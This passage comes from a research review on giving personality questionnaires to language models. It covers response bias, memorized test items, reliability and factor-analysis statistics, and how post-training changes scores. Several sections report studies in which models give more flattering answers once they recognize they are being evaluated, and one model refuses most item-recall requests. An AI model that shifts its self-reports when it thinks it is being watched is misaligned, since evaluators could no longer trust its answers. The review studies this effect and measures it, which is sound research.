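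Contreras also wrote new items about chatbot behavior, such as refusing requests, and obtained alphas of at least 0.93. Three of the five resulting scales mix forward- and reverse-keyed items. Contreras kept only items that grouped together well, which raises alpha, but response bias alone seems unlikely to produce such consistency on mixed scales.

Bias explains most of the differences within a panel of mostly small open models. It probably explains a smaller share of the differences between leading models, but still enough to make comparisons on some traits unreliable.

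### What this means for a profile that most models share

Meyer and colleagues conclude that apparent profiles are artifacts of the instrument, "not properties of the models themselves". Their variance analysis supports this for differences between models but cannot support it for a profile that all the models share, because a shared trait level contributes nothing to the variance.

If all 56 models had a true conscientiousness level of exactly 4.5 and differed only in bias, the correlation between F and R would be +1 and the bias share would be 100 percent. The models would still describe themselves as highly conscientious, and a balanced inventory would show it.

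The share also depends on how much the respondents differ in the trait. If people's trait levels have a standard deviation of 0.7 and their biases one of 0.28, bias accounts for 14 percent of the differences between them. Suppose a group of models has the same spread of bias, but their trait levels have a standard deviation of only 0.12, perhaps because their developers all trained them to be helpful and polite. Bias then accounts for 84 percent. This may be why the correlations among the proprietary models were still positive, even though their bias on two traits was no larger than the median person's.

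Simple arithmetic shows that response bias did not create the flattering profile described earlier. GPT-5 averaged 4.69 on BFI conscientiousness in the survey by Sakai and colleagues. That scale has five forward-keyed and four reverse-keyed items, so a model that answered 5 to everything would score

(5 × 5 + 4 × 1) / 9 = 3.22

and no other uniform answer would score higher. To reach 4.69, GPT-5 must have agreed with the forward-keyed items and disagreed with the reverse-keyed ones. Its neuroticism score of 2.11 is likewise below 2.5, the lowest score that a uniform answer can produce on that scale. The two scores would also require biases in opposite directions.

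The fully balanced BFI-2 protects even better against answers driven by the response scale, and the models Bodroža and colleagues tested with it mostly scored within the normal human range.

Meyer and colleagues' data suggest that not all models have the flattering profile. After they separated out the bias, the 56 models clustered near the midpoint of every trait. This may be because the panel included small models, since Tosato and colleagues found that larger models have more flattering profiles.

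Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on qualities such as concreteness, morality and emotional tone, then divided the variation in the ratings by source. On average, agreement among the models about which words deserve high ratings accounted for 32 percent of the variation. Another 17 percent came from individual models' reactions to particular words, not counting each model's general tendency to give high or low numbers. Word ratings are not personality scores, but the result shows that models can differ in ways that depend on the content of a question.

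A shared profile may still not describe behavior accurately. A tendency to choose the more flattering answer pushes answers to forward- and reverse-keyed items in opposite directions, just as a trait does, so Meyer and colleagues' method would count it as part of the trait.

### Where the bias might come from

Sühr and colleagues suspected that post-training was the cause. Human raters may prefer replies that agree with them, and a model trained on their preferences may learn to agree with questionnaire items too. All three models in that study did lean toward agreement. Meyer and colleagues doubt this explanation because some of the 56 models leaned toward high answers and others toward low ones, whereas a learned habit of agreeing should push them all the same way.

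This argument counts against post-training having one uniform effect. Different companies' methods could still produce different leanings. Testing models before and after post-training would help settle the question, but Meyer and colleagues tested only post-trained models and list this as a limitation.

They have better evidence against a second explanation, that models misread reverse-keyed items because many contain a "not". When they left out the reverse-keyed IPIP-NEO items with negations, the correlations between F and R changed by no more than 0.08. The consistency pattern also appeared on an impulsivity questionnaire in which only one of the 30 items contains an explicit negation.

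Each model's bias was fairly stable within an inventory, so random noise is not the cause. The bias was less stable between questionnaires and behavioral tasks, so a tester cannot measure it once and subtract it from every later score.

Meyer and colleagues ran every test at temperature zero, which may have exaggerated the bias. At that setting, a model that is only slightly more likely to answer 4 than 3 or 2 will always answer 4, so a slight preference can shift its answer by a whole point. Meyer and colleagues think it implausible that random sampling would change their results much. Contreras's extraversion result partly supports this, since the bias still appeared over 30 runs at temperature 1.

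They also treated each model as a single respondent in its default state. Persona prompts that tell models to be shy or outgoing create differences in that trait, so bias could account for a much smaller share of the differences between assigned characters than between default models.

For default characters, Meyer and colleagues recommend fully balanced tests or an analysis that estimates the bias explicitly. Because good reverse-keyed items take work to write, they suggest an easier alternative, reversing the response scale for half of the existing items, which nobody has tested yet. Reversing the scale for all the items did not help, because the direction of the trait relative to the bias was still the same for every item.

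## Memorized tests and socially desirable answers

A balanced inventory corrects for a model's tendency to choose high numbers, but not for a tendency to choose flattering answers. Personality tests and their scoring keys are easy to find online, so many models' training data probably includes them. A model might therefore be able to identify the test, work out how each answer is scored, and answer like someone people admire.

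### What models remember of the tests

*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models for signs of contamination, the presence of a test's items or scoring rules in a model's training data. It used the 44-item BFI, the Short Dark Triad, and questionnaires about values (40 items) and moral judgments. Without access to the training data, the study measured three abilities that a contaminated model should have.

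To measure item memorization, the researchers gave the model an inventory's name and an item number and asked for the exact wording. They measured how similar the reply was to the real item by comparing the embeddings of the two, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They also hid the most informative word in each item and asked the model to supply it. To measure knowledge of scoring, they had the model match items to traits and state how many points each answer earns, including on reverse-keyed items. They also showed the model an item with a target score and asked for the answer that would produce it.

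| Task | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 | Value for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of recalled items (1 = same meaning) | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32 (definition of the trait) |
| Hidden words recovered | 39% | 79% | 16–41%, depending on the inventory (10th percentile of the models) |
| Items matched to traits (F1, 1 = perfect) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.20 (guessing on the BFI) |
| Average error in points per answer | 0.44 | 0.01 | 1.60 (guessing on a five-point scale) |
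| Average error in hitting a target score | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.73 (guessing on a five-point scale) |

For the average model, Han and colleagues' similarity results do not support their conclusion that contamination is evident on all three measures. The comparison value of 0.32 is the similarity between each real item and a short definition of the trait it measures, so the average model's recalled items were no closer to the real ones than those definitions were. A model that knew only what the inventory was about could do as well by inventing a plausible item.

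GPT-5, however, has almost certainly memorized much of the BFI. Its similarity score on the test was 0.67, and it recovered 84 percent of the hidden words. BFI items are only a few words long, so hiding a word like "talkative" leaves very little context for guessing it. When a second model graded the recalled BFI items from 1 (highly dissimilar) to 6 (highly similar), GPT-5 averaged 5.74, while 17 of the other 20 models averaged about 2 or less.

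Some of the other figures are harder to interpret. Models recovered more hidden words on the values questionnaire (57 percent) than on the BFI (34 percent), but the values items are short portraits of a person, which give more context for guessing. The similarity score can also understate memorization, because a model may have memorized an item but not its number. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a similarity score of 0.95 on the moral questionnaire, but it refused 97 percent of the requests, so the score is based on about three replies.

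Matching items to traits accurately is weak evidence that a model has memorized a test, since anyone who has the names of the Big Five can see that an item about being talkative belongs to extraversion. Hitting a target score is also weak evidence, because the prompt contained the item, the trait, the answer options and a reminder about reverse keying. Success on this task also didn't depend on remembering the items. Qwen3-235B recovered only 14 percent of the hidden BFI words but hit the target scores without error, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered 67 percent but missed the target by an average of 0.46 points.

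Even if a model had memorized a personality test and its scoring key, that would not explain a flattering profile. The key only states which answers count toward a trait such as extraversion, and does not mark any as correct, as the key to a mathematics benchmark does. Something else, such as post-training or completed questionnaires in the training data, must lead the model to give the extraverted answer.

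Han and colleagues leave the effect of contamination on default scores to later work. Researchers could test for it by writing new items that match the published ones in content, keying and desirability, and checking that people score the same on both sets. If a model scored better on the published items, especially those it could recite, contamination would be the likely cause. A more direct test would be to train two copies of an open model, adding the inventory and its key to the training text of only one, and compare their default scores.

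### More questions, more flattering answers

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. Lie scales are an unreliable measure of it in chatbots, because a chatbot's virtuous answers may be true. Many chatbots could truthfully agree with "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake", an item from the Marlowe-Crowne scale that *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) cites. *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?* treats GPT-4o's high score on the Eysenck lie scale as a sign of the bias, but the score could also reflect truthful answers.

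An experiment can avoid the problem by varying how easily the model can tell that it is taking a test. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, did this with a 100-item Big Five inventory and eight models, all of them now old. They put between 1 and 20 questions in each prompt and started a new conversation every time. GPT-4's answers became more flattering as the number of questions rose:

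| Trait | 1 question per prompt | 20 questions per prompt | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

The average change of 1.20 standard deviations would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 88th. From 1 question to 10, the change was 1.06 for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.48 for GPT-3.5 and 0.18 for Llama 2.

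Salecha and colleagues argue that the models adjusted their answers when they inferred that someone was evaluating them. Given five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as part of a personality survey more than 90 percent of the time. GPT-3.5, whose answers changed less, did so only 45 percent of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five survey changed its answer to a single question about as much as showing it five questions at once. This last result is their best evidence, because a model that sees one question has no earlier answers to match and no long prompt to influence it.

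The effect also persisted with paraphrased items, random item order and temperatures up to 1.2. Because it appeared with paraphrased items, it did not depend on the models having memorized the exact wording.

To check whether the models were simply agreeing more in longer prompts, Salecha and colleagues made one version of the test with only forward-keyed items and another with only reverse-keyed items. GPT-4's average change was 0.76 points on the forward-keyed version and 0.37 on the reverse-keyed one. Averaging the two changes cancels any extra agreement:

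(0.76 + 0.37) / 2 = 0.57

More than half a point of flattering change therefore remains, assuming the tendency to agree was equally strong on both versions.

The single-question answers may not be the honest ones. Three of GPT-4's five single-question scores were within a quarter of a point of the midpoint. An assistant that receives an isolated question about making friends may pick the middle option because the question hardly applies to it. A full questionnaire, or a statement that this is a personality survey, may prompt it to answer as if the question did apply. In that case, the extra questions led the model to take a position, and any bias lies in which position it takes. This might also partly explain why Meyer and colleagues, who gave every item in a new conversation, found most models near the midpoint.

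In *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, O'Malley (2026) made a similar comparison with the somewhat newer GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-mini and o1. The questionnaires covered anxiety, depression, alcohol use and lifestyle. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, answers were significantly more desirable when the model saw all the items together. GPT-4o mini's GAD-7 anxiety score fell from 15.8 to 7.7, and o1's fell from 13.3 to 10.1. Both exceptions were on the alcohol questionnaire, where GPT-4o barely changed and GPT-4o mini reported more drinking.

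These models were answering as "a random member of the public", so the study does not measure their default characters. Even their lower anxiety scores were far above the general-population average of about 3. Few people have all seven anxiety symptoms at once, so a model that sees the whole list may just be describing a more realistic person. O'Malley acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of being evaluated from other effects of a longer prompt.

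Recognizing a test also doesn't always improve a model's score. In the therapy sessions that Khadangi and colleagues ran, Gemini often recognized the tests but kept reporting symptoms. Gemini 3.0 Pro's score on a worry questionnaire even rose from 76 to the maximum of 80 when the model received all the items at once. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research on evaluation awareness that similarly found that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

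### Giving models a reason to fake

Psychologists also study response distortion by giving people a reason to make a good or bad impression. Popa and colleagues did this in September 2026 with the seven models and scenario questions described earlier. After the baseline test, in which they promised the models privacy, the researchers repeated the questions in four invented situations. Two gave the model a reason to look good and two a reason to look bad, but none included instructions on how to answer. Scores are again percentages of high-trait choices.

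| Situation | Machiavellianism and narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|
| Private answers (baseline) | Machiavellianism highest, narcissism lower | Close to zero in most models |
| Job at a psychological treatment center (fake good) | Fell in most models | Fell in all seven |
| Court review before release from custody (fake good) | Smaller falls and a few slight rises | Mostly small falls, but rose in DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemma 3 |
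| Leadership job that involves harming employees' interests (fake bad) | Rose in most models | Rose in some models, fell or hardly changed in many |
| Court choosing between punishment and treatment (fake bad) | Mixed | Mixed |

The weaker fake-bad results could mean that safety training prevents high scores or that the models did not realize they were supposed to make a bad impression. Popa and colleagues therefore reran both situations, explicitly telling the models to appear ruthless in the job assessment and severely impaired in court. In the job assessment, most models' Machiavellianism and narcissism scores rose by more than 70 percentage points. The increases in court were smaller, which is unsurprising because severe impairment is not a dark trait. GPT-4.1 gave no usable answer to between 37 and 61 percent of the items, mainly in court, so its scores there cover only part of the test.

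These results show that models can choose the dark answers, so inability does not explain their low dark-trait scores. The results are weaker evidence that models try to manage the impression they make. The leadership prompt describes a job that requires decisions that hurt employees, so a harsher answer might sensibly describe what the job demands. All four situations also imply a human respondent, and a model that answers as a job applicant or a prisoner is playing an assigned character.

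Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested a format that makes faking harder. Nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families played 50 characters with known Big Five profiles. The models answered as each character twice, once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. On an ordinary rating scale, the instruction to impress produced a significant change in the desirable direction for all five traits in all nine models.

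The researchers then paired the same statements so that both were almost equally desirable, such as one about treating people equally and one about completing tasks successfully. The model had to say which described the character better and by how much. It could no longer choose a clearly more flattering statement, and only 4 of the 45 changes remained significant. The paired format reproduced the characters' assigned profiles less accurately, though it also collected half as many answers.

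To match the pairs, Okada and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how desirable each statement was. On a separate sample of 100 personality adjectives, both models' ratings correlated at 0.95 with human ratings. Recent models can therefore identify very well which answers look good. The study does not show that they favor those answers when not instructed to.

### Disposition, self-description or adaptation

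A flattering score could accurately describe a trained disposition, such as patience. It could also arise because post-training taught the model to call itself patient without making it treat users more patiently. Or the model could be changing its answers because it recognizes a test, and would otherwise give less flattering ones.

Of these, only adaptation predicts that the same questions will produce different scores when the model has more reason to think someone is assessing it. Salecha and colleagues and Popa and colleagues both found such differences, so adaptation probably contributes to some flattering scores. It explains less convincingly why psychopathy scores were already close to zero when the models were promised privacy. Popa and colleagues' scenario questions asked models to choose between actions, so their results also show that replacing self-ratings with such choices does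 not prevent adaptation.

A trained disposition and a learned self-description can produce identical answers on a questionnaire, so telling them apart requires other evidence. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, rewrote questionnaire items to make the trait behind them less obvious. Eight open models then answered items for the same trait less consistently. Answers that reflect a real disposition should not depend so much on whether the model can tell which trait a question is about, although the disguised items may also have measured the trait less well. Song and colleagues also found that the models' questionnaire profiles agreed only weakly with the kinds of reply the models favored in everyday conversations, which is more direct evidence that the self-descriptions are inaccurate.

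All three explanations could be true of the same model. An assistant might be more patient than most people, describe itself as more patient than it is, and exaggerate further when it recognizes a test. To estimate how much each explanation contributes, researchers would have to compare the model's scores on an obvious test and a disguised one with records of how it treats users.

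## Reliability, factor structure and validity statistics

Before psychologists use a questionnaire with a new population, they check whether its scales are reliable, its items form the expected factors, and its scores relate to other measures as theory predicts. Researchers have run the same checks on language models and reached opposite conclusions, partly because they defined a respondent differently. Some counted each model as one respondent, while others counted each character a model played or each repeated run.

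### How Cronbach's alpha works

Cronbach's alpha compares the variance of a scale's total score with the variances of its items. For a scale with *k* items,

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − Σσ_j² / σ_X²)

where σ_j² is the variance of item *j* across respondents and σ_X² is the variance of the total score. If the items are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is zero. If respondents who score high on one item also score high on the others, the total varies more than that, and alpha rises toward 1.

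Suppose four respondents answer three extraversion items:

| Respondent | Outgoing | Talkative | Energetic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 3 | 13 |
| Variance | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 10 |

The item variances add up to 4.5, so

α = 3/2 × (1 − 4.5/10) = 0.825

which most psychologists would consider good for such a short scale.

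A model could give the same twelve answers if the three items were "outgoing", "organized" and "considerate", which belong to three different traits. This could happen if A were an unpleasant character, D were an admirable one, and the model rated admirable characters highly on everything. Alpha would still be 0.825, but the scale would no longer measure any single Big Five trait. Response bias can inflate alpha in a similar way.

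### Factor analysis and Tucker congruence

Factor analysis can reveal this problem because it examines how items from different scales relate to each other. On a good Big Five inventory, each item loads highly on one factor and near zero on the other four, a pattern called simple structure.

In an exploratory factor analysis, the data determine which items group together. In a confirmatory one, the researcher specifies the groups in advance and calculates how well they reproduce the observed relationships between items. A common measure of this fit is the comparative fit index, which is 1 when the fit is perfect. Psychologists usually want at least 0.95.

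To compare a factor in two populations, researchers use Tucker's congruence coefficient:

φ = Σ a_j b_j / √(Σ a_j² × Σ b_j²)

Here a_j is the loading of item *j* in one population, such as people, and b_j is its loading in the other. The coefficient is 1 when the two sets of loadings are proportional. By convention, values from 0.85 to 0.94 indicate fair similarity, and values of 0.95 or more mean the factors are effectively the same.

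These thresholds are less demanding than they look. Suppose three items have loadings of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1 on a factor in people, and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6 in a model. The third item is barely related to the factor in people but central to it in the model, yet the coefficient is still 0.84, just below the threshold for fair similarity.

### Evidence that the scores are valid

Serapio-García and colleagues make the main statistical case for using human inventories in *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025; preprint 2023). They gave 18 models the IPIP-NEO, the BFI and 11 scales for related qualities: positive and negative emotion, four aspects of aggression, three values and two kinds of creative self-image.

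Every test used the same 1,250 prompt versions described earlier, which combine 50 biographies with five introductory phrases and five answer formats. Each version therefore had a score on every test, and each model gave 523,750 answers.

The next table shows how scores on the two Big Five inventories correlated in some of these models. The first column of figures gives the average correlation between scores for different traits, the second gives the average correlation between scores for the same trait, and the last gives the second figure minus the first. Flan-PaLM is an instruction-tuned version of Google's PaLM, and "B" stands for billions of parameters. The figures for people come from the BFI-2 and other inventories.

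| Respondent | Different traits | Same trait | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B (base) | 0.29 | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 70B (base) | 0.02 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| People | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.51 |

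Instruction tuning made the clearest difference. Every base model failed, whatever its size, while larger instruction-tuned models generally did better than smaller ones. Reliability followed the same pattern. Alpha ranged from −0.55 to 0.67 for the base version of PaLM 62B, but the reliability coefficients of the instruction-tuned version averaged in the mid to high 0.90s.

Serapio-García and colleagues required correlations between scores for the same trait to exceed those for different traits by at least 0.40, which five of the 18 models achieved. In the best models, scores for the same trait correlated more strongly than they do in people, but scores for different traits also correlated about twice as strongly. Using the same prompts for both inventories may have contributed to both results, since a biography or answer format that shifts a model's answers on one inventory probably shifts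 them on the other too.

All these coefficients describe answers that language models gave while playing characters based on biographies. A typical biography mentions a favorite food, an absent father and a job at an animal shelter. An actor could likewise play 50 characters and take two personality tests as each one. If both tests ranked the characters in the same order, that would show that the actor played them consistently, but not what the actor's own personality is like.

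The failure of the base models fits this interpretation. Instruction tuning trains a model to do what a prompt asks, including staying in character, so the higher coefficients may partly measure that skill. Serapio-García and colleagues suggest that the abilities behind instruction following and language understanding also help models imitate human traits.

Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) called the method the first scientifically validated personality test framework for popular chatbots. The journal article's abstract claims validity only for some models "under specific prompting configurations", all of which included an assigned character.

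### Factors that fail to appear

Sühr and colleagues also used assigned characters but examined individual items instead of trait averages. They had Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 complete the BFI-2 as 100 different personas. None of the models produced the simple structure found in people, whether the items came in one conversation or in separate ones. The results for a single conversation were:

| Respondent | Average alpha | Fit of the five-factor model |
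|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.94 | 0.32 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.71 |

Llama 2 had the highest alpha and the worst fit. Sühr and colleagues argue that a high alpha means little when the fit is poor, because alpha measures reliability only if one factor accounts for a scale's items.

The human figure is also well below the conventional threshold of 0.95, and it comes from a different Big Five inventory, so missing that threshold does not by itself show that the models are unusual. GPT-4's fit was much better when the researchers fitted one trait at a time, averaging 0.78 compared with 0.79 for people. This suggests that its poor overall fit came mainly from answers that did not separate the traits well, which would also explain the overlap between traits in the study by Serapio-García and colleagues. Averaging also hides some of the disorder, because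 an average over the IPIP-NEO's 60 items per trait can agree with another test even if the individual items do not form a clean factor.

The choice of personas may also matter. In another experiment, GPT-4 wrote 2,000 personas and then completed a ten-item Big Five test as each one, and the answers did form five clear components. Personas defined by hobbies and jobs might not differ enough in personality for the five factors to emerge.

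In *Cognitive phantoms in large language models through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2025) gave the HEXACO-60 and a 42-item dark-trait questionnaire to three GPT models about 400 times each, without assigning the models characters. They used random temperatures between 0 and 1 and compared the answers with those of 365 people in the UK.

GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items in every run, which prevented a factor analysis. On the HEXACO, the confirmatory analysis of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers produced impossible correlations between factors, greater than 1, and the analysis of GPT-4's answers did not converge. People's answers fitted the expected six factors only moderately well, but an exploratory analysis grouped most of their items sensibly. For both GPT models, the first factor in that analysis consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items.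 A response bias that varied from run to run could produce such a factor.

In people, honesty-humility correlated at −0.57 with the questionnaire's main psychopathy scale. The correlation was −0.24 for GPT-4 and +0.41 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so GPT-3.5 Turbo runs that scored higher on honesty-humility tended to score higher on psychopathy too. Peereboom and colleagues point out that a researcher who looked only at trait averages might have accepted the tests as valid for GPT-4, since its correlation is negative, as it is in people.

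They conclude that models may not have these traits at all, but repeated runs are weak evidence for this because running a model 400 times is like giving one person the test 400 times. A pattern that holds across people need not hold within one person. For example, fast typists generally make fewer mistakes than slow ones, but a given typist makes more mistakes when typing faster.

Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is an assumption. They argue that even if a model is more like an individual, honesty-humility should still correlate negatively with the dark traits, but the typing example shows why it might not.

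### Models as respondents

Psychologists found the Big Five by comparing people, so the closest equivalent is to compare models. In *Personality Without Persons*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) compared 244 models from 49 families. They first assessed whether the items in five Big Five inventories were suitable for describing a language model. The original items were unsuitable, but versions adapted for models could be suitable.

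Differences between the models accounted for only 3 percent of the variance in scores. Four of the five traits also correlated with one another at 0.92 or higher. Any two of them therefore shared at least about 85 percent of their variance, so a model's score on one nearly determined its score on the other.

Comparisons of base models with their instruction-tuned versions suggested that post-training moves scores in the socially desirable direction. If models differ mainly in how far post-training has moved their scores, several desirable traits would rise together and look like a single trait. Response bias could also have contributed to the merging of these traits. The 244 models amount to fewer than 244 independent respondents, because models from the same family often share much of their training.

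Models may have a personality structure of their own even if they lack the Big Five structure. In *Identifying Personality Factors in Large Language Models using a Psycho-Lexical Approach*, Müller and Sütterlin (2025) looked for one by adapting the lexical method that led to the Big Five. They conducted 400 interview-like interactions with various models, rated the models' behavior on common trait adjectives, and ran an exploratory factor analysis on the ratings. They found five stable factors, which they named antagonism, spirit, conscientiousness, negative introversion and simple-mindedness.

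Conscientiousness is the only factor that shares its name with a Big Five trait. Because the scores came from ratings of behavior, a model's habits in answering questionnaires cannot explain the unfamiliar factors. But the factors may partly reflect how a rater uses the adjectives. A rater who considers a reply shallow might rate it low on every adjective related to intelligence, which would help create a factor like simple-mindedness.

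### Do simulated people reproduce the human factors?

Researchers who use models in place of survey participants need the simulated answers to have the same factor structure as human answers, regardless of the model's own character. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (Milano and Marocco, 2026) tested for this structure in answers from two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3-8B.

The researchers summarized the answers of 15,775 people to a 50-item Big Five inventory as five trait scores per person. They then trained small additions to each model to predict each person's answers to 30 of the items from the five scores. Next, they generated new combinations of scores and had the models answer the other 20 items and the BFI-2. For comparison, they described the scores to the unmodified Qwen model in an ordinary persona prompt.

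| Source of the answers | Congruence with people, 20 items | Congruence with people, BFI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen without trait information | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Qwen with a persona prompt | 0.46–0.50 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Qwen trained on human answers | 0.84–0.86 | 0.79–0.80 |
| One half of the human sample compared with the other | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Persona prompts reproduced the human factors poorly. Training brought the answers to about the threshold for fair similarity, but they remained clearly different from those of a second human sample. Neuroticism was the least accurate factor. The similarity after training came partly from the human correlations between the five traits, which the researchers built into the simulated population.

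The results for Qwen2.5-1.5B may understate what persona prompts can achieve, because the model is very small by current standards and Serapio-García and colleagues found that small models were worse at answering in character. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) used larger and newer models, including Gemma 4 and DeepSeek V4-Flash. They gave each model information about a real person, such as earlier survey answers, and had it predict that person's answers to a Big Five inventory. They then looked for clusters of items that varied together.

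On one inventory, Gemma 4's answers formed the five expected clusters whatever information the prompt contained, even if it was only demographic details. Since age and occupation are weak predictors of personality, the model probably grouped the items by their meaning. No model matched people in how strongly each item was associated with its cluster. More than half of the items differed significantly, and the associations were often stronger in the simulated data. The simulated people were apparently more consistent, and perhaps more stereotyped, than the real ones.

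### A model, a character or a run

Much of the disagreement disappears once the results are arranged by what the researchers counted as a respondent:

| Study | Respondent | Source of the differences | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serapio-García and colleagues | Version of a prompt | Character and wording | Two inventories agree in large instruction-tuned models |
| Sühr and colleagues | Character | Character | No clean Big Five structure |
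| Peereboom and colleagues | Repeated run | Chance and temperature | No HEXACO structure |
| Zierahn and colleagues | Model | Training | Four of the Big Five merge |
| Müller and Sütterlin | Interview | Model and conversation | Five factors unlike the human ones |

The evidence is fairly favorable for assigned characters. When a large instruction-tuned model scores one character as more extraverted than another on the IPIP-NEO, it usually does so on the BFI too, although the traits are less distinct in its scores than in people's. The remaining conflict between the two studies of characters probably comes from their use of different models and inventories, and from comparing trait averages with single items.

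Any claim that one assistant is by default more conscientious than another depends on how well the test works across models. Results for characters and repeated runs cannot support such a claim. The direct evidence from Zierahn and colleagues counts against it, as does Meyer and colleagues' finding that response bias dominates the differences between models. A single model's score could still be informative if it predicted that model's behavior, because prediction does not require models as a group to show the human five factors.

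### Questionnaires as evidence for questionnaires

These studies usually compare personality scores only with other questionnaires, if they compare them with anything outside the inventory. In Flan-PaLM 540B, for example, conscientiousness correlated at 0.74 with valuing achievement and 0.73 with valuing conformity. These correlations have the same direction as in people, but a model could produce them from the meaning of the items alone, because a consistent character who claims to work hard should also claim to care about success.

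A halo effect, a general tendency to portray characters as either admirable or not, can also produce such correlations. Milano and Marocco measured how much this effect could explain. They gave their simulated people questionnaires about grit, self-esteem, leadership and procrastination, and calculated how each related to the Big Five. These patterns had an average correlation of 0.87 with those published for people.

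They then made the same comparison using a simple rule instead of a model. The rule assumed that every desirable outcome goes with high openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness and low neuroticism, and that procrastination goes with the opposite pattern. It reached 0.82. The rule did at least as well as the trained model on self-esteem and leadership, and the model did better only on grit and procrastination.

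Several of the 11 outside scales that Serapio-García and colleagues used also measure desirable traits, such as positive emotion and creativity, or undesirable ones, such as aggression, so a halo effect would produce many of the expected correlations. The researchers recognized the risk of validating questionnaires with other questionnaires, so they had four models write social media posts as various characters and used separate software to rate the personality in the posts. These ratings had an average correlation of 0.67 with the questionnaire scores. But the prompts specified how strongly each character should express a particular trait, so the agreement may only show that the models followed the same instruction in both tasks.

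## How training and prompting change measured personality

Correlations between questionnaires don't show what produced the scores. Researchers can get closer to the cause by changing one thing, such as the model's training or instructions, and giving the questionnaire again.

### From base model to assistant

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared six small open base models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families with their instruction-tuned versions to see how post-training affects the scores. Each model answered the 44-item BFI and a questionnaire about self-regulation, which covers self-control and the pursuit of goals. Each model answered every item 27 times, three times for each combination of three temperatures and three system prompts.

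The instruction-tuned models scored higher on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism. Extraversion and conscientiousness did not differ significantly. A stronger tendency to agree with test items cannot explain this pattern. It could raise openness, because most of the BFI's openness items are forward-keyed, but it would also raise neuroticism, because five of the eight neuroticism items are forward-keyed.

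The size of the changes is less certain than their direction. Han and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate the odds that a set of trait scores came from an instruction-tuned model. The coefficient for openness was 1.48, so a rise of one standard deviation in openness, with the other scores unchanged, multiplies the odds by e^1.48, or about 4.4. The coefficient for neuroticism was −1.20, so the same rise in neuroticism multiplies the odds by 0.30. They interpret the openness coefficient as openness being about 1.5 standard deviations higher after post-training, but a logistic coefficient doesn't measure how much a trait changed.

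Post-training also significantly reduced the variance of answers for self-regulation and for every Big Five trait except agreeableness. In their introduction, Han and colleagues put the drop in variability at 40 percent for the Big Five and 45 percent for self-regulation, without naming the measure. In a figure caption, they put it at 60 to 66 percent, measured by the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a score from the median. The larger figures are hard to reconcile with the lack of a significant change in agreeableness.

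Base models' near-random answers also pull every trait score toward 3, the midpoint of the scale. Part of the apparent shift in personality after further training may therefore come from the model starting to respond to what the items mean.

In the instruction-tuned models, self-regulation scores rose with openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, and fell with neuroticism. Han and colleagues see this as a more coherent personality, because most of these links also appear in people. But a halo effect would also produce these links, and the largest coefficient was for extraversion, for which human studies give mixed results.

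Training on ordinary text, without any examples of how an assistant should behave, might also change a model's scores. In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) continued the pretraining of the base model Llama-3-8B on different kinds of writing. They sorted parts of a large public text collection into 11 corpora, one for each role, including a legal analyst, a biomedical expert and a literary classicist. They sampled about 68.6 million tokens from each corpus to keep the amounts of text comparable. They then trained a separate copy of the model for each role, using only next-token prediction, and gave every copy the Machine Personality Inventory.

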